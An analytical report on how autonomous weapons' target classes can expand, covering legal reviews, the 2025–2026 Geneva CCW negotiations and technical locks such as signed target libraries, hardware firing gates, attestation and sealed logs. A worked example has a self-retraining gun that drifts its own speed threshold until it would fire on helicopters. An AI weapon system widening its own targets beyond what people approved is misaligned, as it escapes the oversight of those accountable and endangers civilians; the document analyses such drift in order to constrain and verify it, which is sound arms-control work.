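Buchan adds that developers cannot always explain why a network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be partly due to luck. Training data may be biased or incomplete. An enemy can also exploit the classifier, for example by altering a school bus's appearance so that the weapon mistakes it for a military transport. Test results also go out of date if the weapon keeps learning after the tests.

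Buchan answers that reviewers who remain unsatisfied can impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, a stable and predictable environment, or direct human control at all times. Limiting a base-defence gun to defensive use would do little, since it is defensive already. A stable and predictable environment is hard to ensure beside a public road, so direct human control is the remaining option, at least for vehicles.

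### Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how states conduct their reviews. The policies of three countries show that wording can matter a great deal when a weapon is updated.

Britain has the clearest rule. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) lists data links and "software used for processing target data" among the things that need legal review, and says that novel uses of existing equipment may need one too. It also commits the government to a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. A British programme office would find it hard to argue that the light-vehicle library fell outside that policy. By contrast, Buchan notes that the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not methods of warfare in general, so a commander's new use of an unchanged gun could go unreviewed.

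In a 2017 paper quoted by Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland say that a targeting sensor installed as a critical component of a missile system "does need to be considered" when lawyers review that system. A target library seems just as critical, since the sensor can't recognise anything without it. But their example is a part supplied with the weapon, and it is less clear how they would treat a library file added ten years later. They also distinguish a method of warfare, an established way of using a weapon, from the tactics of soldiers on the battlefield. A standing order to use the drone gun against trucks would presumably count as a method, while one crew's improvised use might not.

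Australia has gone furthest in adapting its reviews to autonomy. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland, an Australian defence official, explains that a traditional review determines whether a weapon can be used lawfully and leaves the commander to judge each attack. This is not enough when software does part of the targeting. Australia's revised guide therefore adds a "functional review", which identifies each targeting task the software performs, the law that governs it and the standard it must meet. Testers then try the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. A functional review of the drone gun might find that it can lawfully pick out armed trucks in open desert but not on market day. Australia planned to trial functional reviews for 12 to 24 months from March 2024.

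### Reviewing a weapon throughout its life

The Australian guide also extends review across a weapon's whole life. Lawyers advise the designers at the start, decide on legality before the weapon enters service and then monitor it in use. The argument for this is strongest for weapons that change often. If the drone gun receives a new library every month, a judgement made three years ago was based on a different version of the weapon, and nobody may notice when small updates have added up to a new target class.

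Buchan disagrees that states must review AI weapons continuously, because he thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. On this reading, lawyers don't need to do a full review of every bug fix, but someone must still do a small review of each update to decide whether it is material.

The practical objection to legal review of modified weapons is that it causes delay. McKee and Colclough warn that the US Army's central review office "cannot possibly keep pace" with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine. They propose letting legal advisers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system while regional commands review modifications. Buchan is doubtful about battlefield reviews because a commander and a legal adviser may lack both the technical knowledge to judge an AI system and access to anyone who has it.

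Both sides have a point, and reviews could be divided according to whether an update changes the target class. A lawyer in the field could clear a library retrained to recognise the same drones under new paint, provided testers had repeated the checks on civilian objects. An update that added vehicles would go to headquarters. Ukraine's experience may show whether this division can work. In April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss, among other things, reviews of continually updated systems, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment*, a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

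Faster reviews would not make reviewers more independent, because the defence ministry that wants a weapon usually also employs them. The ICRC guide calls for impartiality and says it is difficult to justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding, but only two of the states with published procedures expressly allow a decision to be appealed or reconsidered. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists reviewers' independence among the themes that governments address in their submissions, along with the modifications that call for a new review.

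Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well any of this works. Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for classifying their reviews, but says this raises doubts about whether they conduct them rigorously, or at all. Governments have become more willing to describe their procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series, where officials presented their national practices. But the non-profit Article 36 (2016) complained that calls for openness have tended to concern procedures rather than results. A neighbouring state can learn that Britain reviews targeting software, for example, but not necessarily whether a particular British gun may fire at trucks.

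The ICRC supports rigorous legal reviews but says they are no substitute for international limits on autonomous weapons, partly because states disagree about what limits existing law already contains. Two honest reviewers in different countries could examine the same light-vehicle library and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is lawful.

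## The Geneva draft rules on target types and self-modification

For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have discussed the kind of international limits that the ICRC wants. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 states have ratified and which has protocols on mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The mandate includes the words "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between.

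The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, merged the states' proposals into one document and kept revising it, so it is called the "rolling text". The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, since nothing counted as agreed until everything was. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target parameters. Weapons that only destroy objects are included, so a gun that shoots down uncrewed drones counts as "lethal" in the talks.

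### What the December text would limit

Three of its measures bear directly on target class.

| Measure | What states should do | What the text leaves to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously | Every value |
| Self-modification | Ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | What counts as a mission parameter, and as significant |
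| Perimeter | Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects" | Where the perimeter runs, and how large it is |

An army that restricted a gun to "air and ground targets, for one year, within our borders" would have limited the types of target, the duration and the area. An ICRC delegate defended the generality of the draft measures at the group's last session, pointing out that they set no maximum area or time and reflect what armed forces already do (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). That should make the measures easy to accept, but under them a target class will stay narrow only if the state wants it to.

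The limit on the number of engagements helps even when the target profile is wrong. The hypothetical base-defence gun with the light-vehicle library mistook about five farm pick-ups a day for armed ones. If it had to stop after one engagement until an operator renewed its permission, it could hit at most one pick-up before somebody checked. A ship facing dozens of drones would need a much higher limit.

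A perimeter confines the weapon to surroundings that its reviewers have presumably considered. But a state can move the weapon and draw a new perimeter around it. If South Korea moved a sentry gun from its northern border to a base in Iraq, it would only have to mark a perimeter around the base.

### A gun that learns and a technician with a file

The self-modification measure looks like the strongest barrier to scope creep. To test it, suppose a gun has the 150 m/s speed gate from the worked example and retrains itself every night on that day's radar data. Attackers keep sending slower drones, so the software lowers the gate by 1 m/s a night, which is never a change of more than 2%. After 91 nights the gate is at 59 m/s, and the gun will fire at a helicopter flying at 60 m/s.

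It is unclear whether the measure forbids this, because the text does not define its key terms. The commander might have ordered the weapon to shoot drones within two kilometres until dawn. The software has changed none of those parameters, only the speeds at which it treats something as a drone. In the terms used earlier, P has grown while C has stayed the same. The reference to machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to cover such a case, but a government could argue that they meant to cover only changes to the orders.

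"Significantly" is just as awkward, because the text doesn't specify whether to compare the new gate with the previous night's or with the one officials approved. The change is a trivial 1 m/s by the first comparison and an enormous 91 m/s by the second. "Human intervention" could mean as little as a technician clicking "accept" every morning without looking at the numbers.

If the gun cannot learn and a technician loads a file that lowers the gate from 150 to 40 m/s, the self-modification measure does not apply, because a person made the change. The same is true of a file that adds light vehicles. The limit on types of targets does not prevent either change, since the state can write a longer list of types.

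A separate paragraph recommends that states review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Both files should qualify. But the state that wants the change decides whether its impact is significant and then conducts the review itself. The review can stop a change only if it is unlawful.

The draft is therefore stricter about a machine changing its own gate than about a government changing it much further. This is because an official can refuse to order an update and can answer for it afterwards. The measure protects human responsibility, which is worth protecting, but it doesn't keep the target class fixed. A state can get round it by sending each week's recordings to the factory, retraining the software there and having a technician install the result. The gun would end up with much the same profile as if its software had retrained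 itself.

Some participants saw part of this problem. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that at an online meeting in January a few of them worried about the word "significantly" and about AI systems that developers update continuously. They wanted modifications to trigger new training and technical support. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete "significant" from the paragraph on reviews. Its *Box IV* (2026) also warns that the simulations the draft recommends can predict behaviour only for simpler, deterministic weapons. If states deleted the word, reviewers would see more updates, but states would then need another way to exempt trivial ones.

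### What changed by September

The chair issued a rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By July the restriction to military objects was gone. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objects to the removal and cites the May and December 2025 versions as examples of texts that included the restriction. It does not cite the June version, so the restriction had probably been dropped by June.

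Although the text got weaker in some ways, the July draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in their operation. Participants in the January meeting had complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

Much of this progress was lost in the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September. By the time delegates debated the chair's revised paragraphs, the number of engagements was no longer on the list of limits, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC's delegate accepted that "can" required only that users be able to impose some of the limits, not that they do so, and argued that states could not dilute such a minimum any further.

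American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations and a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Austria told a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

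| Subject | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone by July, probably by June | The ICRC asked for it back in the final week |
| Number of engagements | Included | The ICRC's August paper raised no objection on this point | Missing from the chair's paragraphs in the final week |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Missing | Included in July | Removed on the final day |
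| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | | Removed on the final day |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system alone | | Apparently kept in some form |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | The same terms in July | "Control and human judgment" |

Dropping the word "predictable" matters for target classes because an owner who cannot predict what a weapon will fire at does not know its target profile. In den Bosch said the final report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But an army could now claim to understand a turret's effects in general without showing that the turret picks out the same objects every time.

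The evidence that the self-modification measure survived is a statement Turkey's delegate made a few hours before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate said for the record that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On that reading, the gun that lowers its own gate could comply as long as somebody had authorised it to shoot drones.

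The definition of an autonomous weapon fared better. In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The definition therefore has no exemption for defensive weapons, unlike the Pentagon's directive. It also appears to cover the Super aEgis II, even though that weapon's autonomous mode requires a password.

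He also closed a possible loophole. The definition treats targets differently when personnel have chosen a "specific group", such as a particular formation, but a system that finds its own targets within a "category or class" is still an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 glossary makes the same distinction.

### The ICRC's two additions

In August the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions that would limit target classes. One would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It would exclude objects that become military only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

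The other addition would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost unchanged from the Mine Ban Treaty, but the ICRC has improved on the treaty by covering weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a government could not escape the ban by saying that it had designed the gun for drones. Because the proposal mentions the target profile, inspectors would also have something to test besides the maker's intentions.

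| Weapon | Restriction to objects military by nature | Prohibition of weapons triggered by people |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence against missiles and warplanes | Allowed | Allowed, since the profile represents a missile or aircraft |
| Ship gun firing automatically at boats | Allowed against naval craft, but not against a fishing boat that attackers have borrowed | Allowed, unless the gun also targets swimmers |
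| Sentry gun with an autonomous mode | Of little relevance, since its targets are people | Banned |
| Sentry gun that only a soldier can fire | Not covered | Not covered |
| Counter-drone turret | Allowed against military attack drones such as the Shahed, doubtful against shop-bought drones | Allowed |

Air defences could thus keep doing the job for which states first accepted them, but the rules would restrict uses added later. Phalanx, for example, could not fire automatically at small boats on a threatening course, though its crew could still shoot at one after looking at the sensor picture.

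Counter-drone turrets would be the hardest case. Armies use large numbers of commercial drones, which are probably military by use and not by nature. A strict reading would require a person to approve each shot at one. A lenient reading would treat a drone with a grenade attached as a new military object, but the turret's camera may not be able to see the grenade. If the restriction returns to the text, negotiators will need to settle how it applies to these drones, since few armies would accept a rule that left their troops exposed to the most common ones.

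The prohibition would restrict sentry guns more than today's safeguards do. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a password would probably not be enough, and DODAAM would have to remove the Super aEgis II's autonomous mode, as the US Army removed Spider's. Israel's turrets in Hebron and on the Gaza barrier would remain lawful under this rule as long as they really cannot fire without a soldier. Like the Pentagon's limit to materiel targets, the rule would not protect people inside equipment.

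The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons could fire automatically at people without endangering civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. The prohibition has to cover sentry guns because their owners can move them, although defenders of these guns can cite the demilitarized zone between the Koreas as an exception.

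### Which states want new rules

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states, including the Nordic countries, that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Creutz 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined (Varella 2026, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*). By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among the supporters, just over half of the convention's parties. The CCW decides by consensus, however, so any member can still block a decision.

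Russia is the clearest opponent of new binding rules. It told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. ThePrint reported that the United States also opposes new binding rules. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Turkey said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that even the paragraphs containing "must" only restated each state's existing obligations.

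Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons, whatever the technology. It does much less to prevent a state from expanding a gun's targets from missiles to boats and then to trucks, since each addition may be lawful. A state that accepts only existing law therefore accepts hardly any limit on scope creep, even if it obeys that law.

Other governments accept new wording but want it flexible. Canada said the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. Britain welcomed the final report and wanted a new mandate with broad support. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because the older phrase might imply continuous supervision. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters or switch it on. China said it supported developing rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate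 acceptable to everyone.

Ireland and others wanted people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate raised the best practical objection, which was that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving nobody time to intervene meaningfully. This is true when Phalanx is used against a missile. The ICRC's delegate partly agreed, saying that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, only over its effects. But Singapore's objection doesn't apply to limits on the types of targets, because a crew sets those before the attack and they don't delay firing.

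### The November decision

At their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, CCW members had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of how the plan shrank is the most detailed.

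Over the final night, the proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

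ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether its rules would be binding. The experts, who have two years to write it, may still include limits on target types, but the mandate no longer requires them to include any prohibition or restriction. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

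The seven sponsors could try to negotiate a treaty in a different forum that doesn't require consensus, as states did for mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they now have to. Such a treaty could adopt both of the ICRC's additions in full. It would probably not bind Russia or the United States at first, so it would leave out many of the weapons whose target classes have grown most.

### Who would check

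The December text does not provide for outside verification. Each state would review its own weapons, test them, and investigate incidents through "internal mechanisms". States could voluntarily exchange information about their legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. No state would have to declare a weapon's target class, admit an inspector or disclose a new target library.

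The draft rules require little reporting. For example, they let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception that the chair said came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A participant in the January meeting pointed out that the chair had left out that convention's reporting and transparency duties.

The later texts do not seem to have filled the gap. In den Bosch's summary of the final report mentions a definition, legal requirements, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but no inspections or declarations. The ICRC's two additions would make the rules clearer but would not assign anyone to check compliance. This is partly because a list of elements is not yet a treaty, and governments rarely design inspections before they know what they have banned.

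Turkey has already objected to one way of checking, insisting in its statement of 4 September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Other arms producers are likely to take the same view. An inspector would then need a way to confirm which target library a weapon was running without reading the library's contents.

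## Technical locks on target libraries and proof that they hold

A technical lock is a physical, electronic or cryptographic barrier to changing what a weapon engages. An effective lock would make an inspector's job easier because the weapon's owner could not readily make such a change. It would still hinder people who decided to break the rules, whereas treaties, directives and legal reviews depend on people obeying them even when they have strong reasons not to.

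The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. President Kennedy ordered these links in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where visiting inspectors had found armed bombs on allied aircraft with a single American sentry on guard. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The link controls who can fire the weapon but not what they can fire it at, so a crew with the code can use the bomb on a missile silo or a city. A lock for a ship's gun would have to do almost the reverse, letting the crew fire at once but only at certain kinds of object.

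### Sensors and mounts

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, describes firing cutout cams, metal parts that technicians shape separately for each gun. When the gun points toward a danger zone, such as its own ship's superstructure, the cam interrupts both the mechanical and the electrical firing circuits. The Navy does not consider its guns aligned until someone has checked the cams, because ships have suffered numerous casualties by firing into themselves.

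A similar stop could keep a counter-drone turret from shooting at people and lorries. If the stop keeps the barrel at least 5 degrees above the horizontal, the lowest possible shot is 87 metres up at a range of one kilometre (1,000 × tan 5°), ignoring the bullet's drop. On flat ground, the gun therefore cannot aim at anything on a road. But the stop also protects low-flying drones. A drone approaching at a height of 50 metres stays below the line of fire until it is about 570 metres away. At 200 km/h, it is then 10 seconds from the gun. Without the stop, the gun could have started firing at one kilometre, when the drone was 18 seconds away.

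Sensors can act as locks too. Phalanx could not search for boats by their heat until engineers added a camera, and a mine with only a magnetic fuse is unlikely to go off under a person. This kind of lock has no key. Changing it takes a workshop and new parts, and an inspector can often see the result, so it is durable but slow to adapt. It works only where the unwanted targets differ in direction or in a physical property, so a steel stop cannot separate a drone from a helicopter. It is also weaker on a weapon that receives its targets from other radars over a network.

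### Fixed circuits and read-only memory

Engineers can also build a rule into a circuit, or write it into memory that the weapon's computer can read but not alter. *M197 Weapon Command/Control System*, a 2011 presentation on the 20 mm gun of the US Navy's MH-60S helicopter, lists "No microcontroller or embedded software" among the design objectives for the gun's control unit. The engineers also isolated the unit from the aircraft's other systems, except for power, safety interlocks and the triggers. They wanted the gun to stay safe despite electrical interference, broken parts and human mistakes. A person chooses the gun's targets, so there was no target library to protect, but the design suggests that a modern gun's firing controls can work without software that an update could change.

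A speed gate would fit easily into such a circuit. If the 150 m/s threshold from the worked example were in read-only memory, nobody could lower it by loading a file. A technician would have to open the gun and replace a chip, so the people who make, store and fit the chips would effectively control the threshold. That is a stronger barrier than the US Army is known to have placed on Spider's autonomous function. The Army deleted the function from Spider's software, but programmers could write it again.

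The drawback is that corrections become as slow as additions, since both require a technician to visit every gun. A navy could compromise by making only the outer limit permanent. With a floor of 40 m/s in read-only memory, it could load a file that raised the gate to 70 m/s to spare helicopters, and later lower it again, but never below 40. When choosing the floor, the navy would have to guess how slow future attackers might be. If it had chosen 150 m/s in 1980, its guns could not automatically engage propeller drones today.

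### A library that several people must sign

A cryptographic lock lets a target library change only if certain people consent. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string. To sign a library, an official combines its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

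When the weapon starts up, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. Each piece then checks the one after it, and the last piece checks the target library. If a signature is wrong, the file does not load. Phones and computers routinely use this kind of secure start-up.

If only the programme office holds the key, the lock stops everyone else from changing the target library but not the programme office itself. A stronger version requires several signatures, for example from the programme office, the legal reviewer and the test office. The hypothetical update that added light vehicles to a drone gun's library would then need the reviewer's signature to load, even if the programme office logged it as routine maintenance.

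Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe such a scheme for AI chips, in which an extra processor controls what each chip may run. In their basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all must sign any change to the rules. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, so nobody can keep running an old version. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current one. Otherwise the chip locks down or returns to restrictive baseline rules.

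Locking down would be unacceptable for a ship's gun, but reverting to a baseline would suit it well. When a library that included drones expired, the gun could return to one that contained only fast missiles. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet that allows rules to become only more permissive. A weapon would need the opposite, so that any one signature could narrow the target profile but widening it would require all of them. The start-up program can enforce this when the profile is a table of values, because a change such as raising the minimum speed from 40 to 60 m/s can only remove objects from the profile. It cannot enforce this for a trained model, because any retraining may add objects.

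A signature also ties a legal approval to a particular file. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of autonomous systems that would record the state of each system's model. A weapons review would apply only to that state, and a system would lose its authority to act after an unauthorised learning update. This would deal well with a gun that retrains itself every night, although they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

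### An independent gate

A signature proves that somebody approved a target library, but it doesn't limit how broad the library can be. An independent gate limits what the weapon can fire at, whatever the library contains. The gate is a small, separate unit between the weapon's computer and its trigger that breaks the firing circuit unless the object meets a few simple conditions. For a counter-drone turret, the gate might require the object to be at least 30 metres above the ground and moving at 20 m/s or more.

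| Object (illustrative height and speed) | Gate |
|---|---|
| Shahed-type drone (100 m, 56 m/s) | Permits fire |
| Helicopter (150 m, 60 m/s) | Permits fire |
| Goose (50 m, 18 m/s) | Blocks fire |
| Quadcopter hovering with a grenade (40 m, 0 m/s) | Blocks fire |
| Pick-up truck (ground, 14 m/s) | Blocks fire |
| Person (ground, 2 m/s) | Blocks fire |

The gate protects the pick-up and the person whatever the library contains, and engineers can test it as they would any simple rule. The helicopter's safety still depends on the classifier. The gate also blocks fire on the hovering quadcopter, which an army would badly want to shoot, so the army would soon press for a lower minimum speed. The owner can hold the key to these limits alone, share it with other signatories, or put the limits in read-only memory.

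A gate of this kind also makes it easier to separate corrections from additions. Technicians could retrain the classifier without extra signatures, because the gate would still exclude everything on the ground. Only a change to the gate would need everyone's consent. The gate can separate classes that differ physically, such as drones and people, but not aircraft of the same speed and size.

Cutouts on naval weapons already block fire in certain directions. Blycha and colleagues propose putting limits in dedicated hardware beneath the main software, so that they still apply if an intruder takes over the operating system. The hardware that enforces these limits also needs independent measurements, because if it gets a target's height and speed from the main radar, it will repeat that radar's mistakes.

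### Models trained to resist reuse

Some researchers have tried to put the lock inside the model. Non-transferable learning trains a model to perform well on permitted data and badly on barred data. The basic method minimises

L = L(permitted) − λ × L(barred).

Each L on the right measures the model's errors on that data, and λ sets the weight of the barred data. The minus sign makes training favour a model that fails on the barred data.

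Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, tested five such methods on nine groups of image collections. In one test, an ordinary model correctly identified 88.2% of the permitted photographs and 65.7% of the barred ones. The original non-transferable method cut accuracy on the barred photographs to 9.9%, about the same as guessing, while accuracy on the permitted ones fell only to 83.9%. On a harder group of images, the same method cut permitted accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%, and an anti-drone gun with that accuracy would fail to recognise nearly all the drones it was meant to target.

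None of the five methods fully withstood retraining on the barred photographs, which raised accuracy on them to between 15.9% and 72.9%, depending on the method. With the most resistant method, this retraining also ruined the model's performance on permitted photographs, so a thief who tried to convert a gun this way would be left with one that recognised both old and new targets poorly. But other forms of retraining raised that method's accuracy on barred photographs above 60%.

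The tests are also easier than what a weapon would require. Both sets of photographs showed the same kinds of object, whereas the lock on a drone gun would have to prevent the model from learning a new kind, such as lorries. Only two of the eleven methods compared in Hong and colleagues' survey handle barred data whose categories differ from those of the permitted data.

Later work gives little reason for more confidence. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four related methods often failed when the retraining differed from what the designers had anticipated. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such training can at best make harmful retraining onerous. It may not even hinder a weapon's owner, who usually has the original data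 and can train a new model from scratch.

### Proving which library a weapon is running

Suppose a state declares that all its counter-drone turrets use library version 12. It gives inspectors the library's hash but keeps the library itself secret. Later the inspectors request an attestation, a cryptographic report of the software a device is running, from a turret. A protected chip in the turret computes the hashes of the software and library, then signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. The inspectors send a fresh random number with each request, and the chip signs it too, so the owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

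A short table of speeds needs extra protection, because someone could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. This cryptographic commitment hides the contents and stops the state from changing them later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the technique to warhead declarations. A state can commit to a complete declaration at the start and open it in stages as trust grows.

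The inspectors must also trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking down if the two disagree. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If testers examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed logs

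An older proposal leaves the software alone and seals a record of each use of force. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. They thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that software contains no autonomous option, so they set out to prove that a person had ordered each attack. Their system would work as follows:

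1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key containing a personal code, and the weapon works only with both.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" on the console computes a hash of the last part of that record and stores it with the time. The box is "glass" because its hardware and software are open to everyone. The hash and the time together form a use-of-force identifier.
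4. A second glass box, on the weapon, receives the identifier and records when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the identifiers and check the boxes, while the state keeps the full records.

If someone later alleges that the weapon fired by itself, the organisation can ask the state for the record and check it against its hash, which will no longer match if anyone has edited the record. The time the console recorded for the order must also be earlier than the time the weapon recorded for the shot, since an order that arrived after the shot could not have caused it.

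Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive systems from their proposed ban, such as those that intercept missiles and shells moving too fast for people to react. People would still have to supervise these systems, and none could fire automatically at humans. Gubrud and Altmann wanted safeguards to verify that an accountable commander and operator were in charge of the exempt systems too.

An automatic gun doesn't receive an order for each shot, so its record would need different contents. It could include the radar track, the camera picture, the mode the crew had chosen and the hash of the target library. If a ship's gun sank a fishing boat, an inquiry could then establish whether it had fired automatically and which library it was using. The log could reveal a widened target class the first time the gun acted on it, but could not prevent that first attack.

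They also expected that anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the recorded times would show when and how often each weapon had fired, which an enemy might find useful.

Newer cryptography could let a state answer some questions without fully opening its records. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to check compliance, cites a test in which such a proof took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for controlling a gun but fast enough for an inquiry, especially since a turret's classifier is probably much smaller.

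### How many weapons to inspect

Inspectors could not visit every turret in a large fleet, but they could check a random sample. If a fraction f of the turrets have altered libraries and the inspectors choose n turrets at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5% altered and 45 inspections, this is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.10, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one altered turret.

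| Share of the fleet altered | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The size of a large fleet hardly matters, so 45 inspections work almost as well for 20,000 turrets as for 2,000. A small fleet needs fewer. If a navy has altered three of its 60 guns, also 5%, 32 inspections are enough. Small-scale cheating is harder to catch. A state that altered ten turrets out of 1,000 would have a better than even chance of escaping detection in 45 inspections.

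The calculation assumes that an inspection never misses an altered library. If inspections miss one in five, the 90% falls to 84%. The calculation also assumes that the state has registered every turret and cannot restore the old library after learning of a visit but before the inspectors arrive. Remote attestation would help prevent such a restoration, since a turret can respond within seconds and inspectors can query the whole fleet.

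A right to inspect is also worth little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties demand "challenge inspections", but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, none has ever taken place.

### What a matching hash leaves open

If all 45 hashes match, the inspectors know that those turrets contain the declared software, but not what the turrets will fire at. An expert who is allowed to read the library can work out most of the target profile if it is a table of speeds and sizes, but would learn very little from reading a trained model.

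*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI systems with the weapons covered by earlier treaties, which experts could check against objective standards using physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two had different warhead configurations. No comparable measurement reveals in advance what harm an AI system might do.

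What the weapon attacks can also change while the hash stays the same. A classifier trained before delivery drones were common may treat the first one it detects as an attack drone. When the hash does change, it doesn't show why. Correcting one digit and adding lorries as a target class both produce an entirely new hash, so the inspectors would need an explanation after every update.

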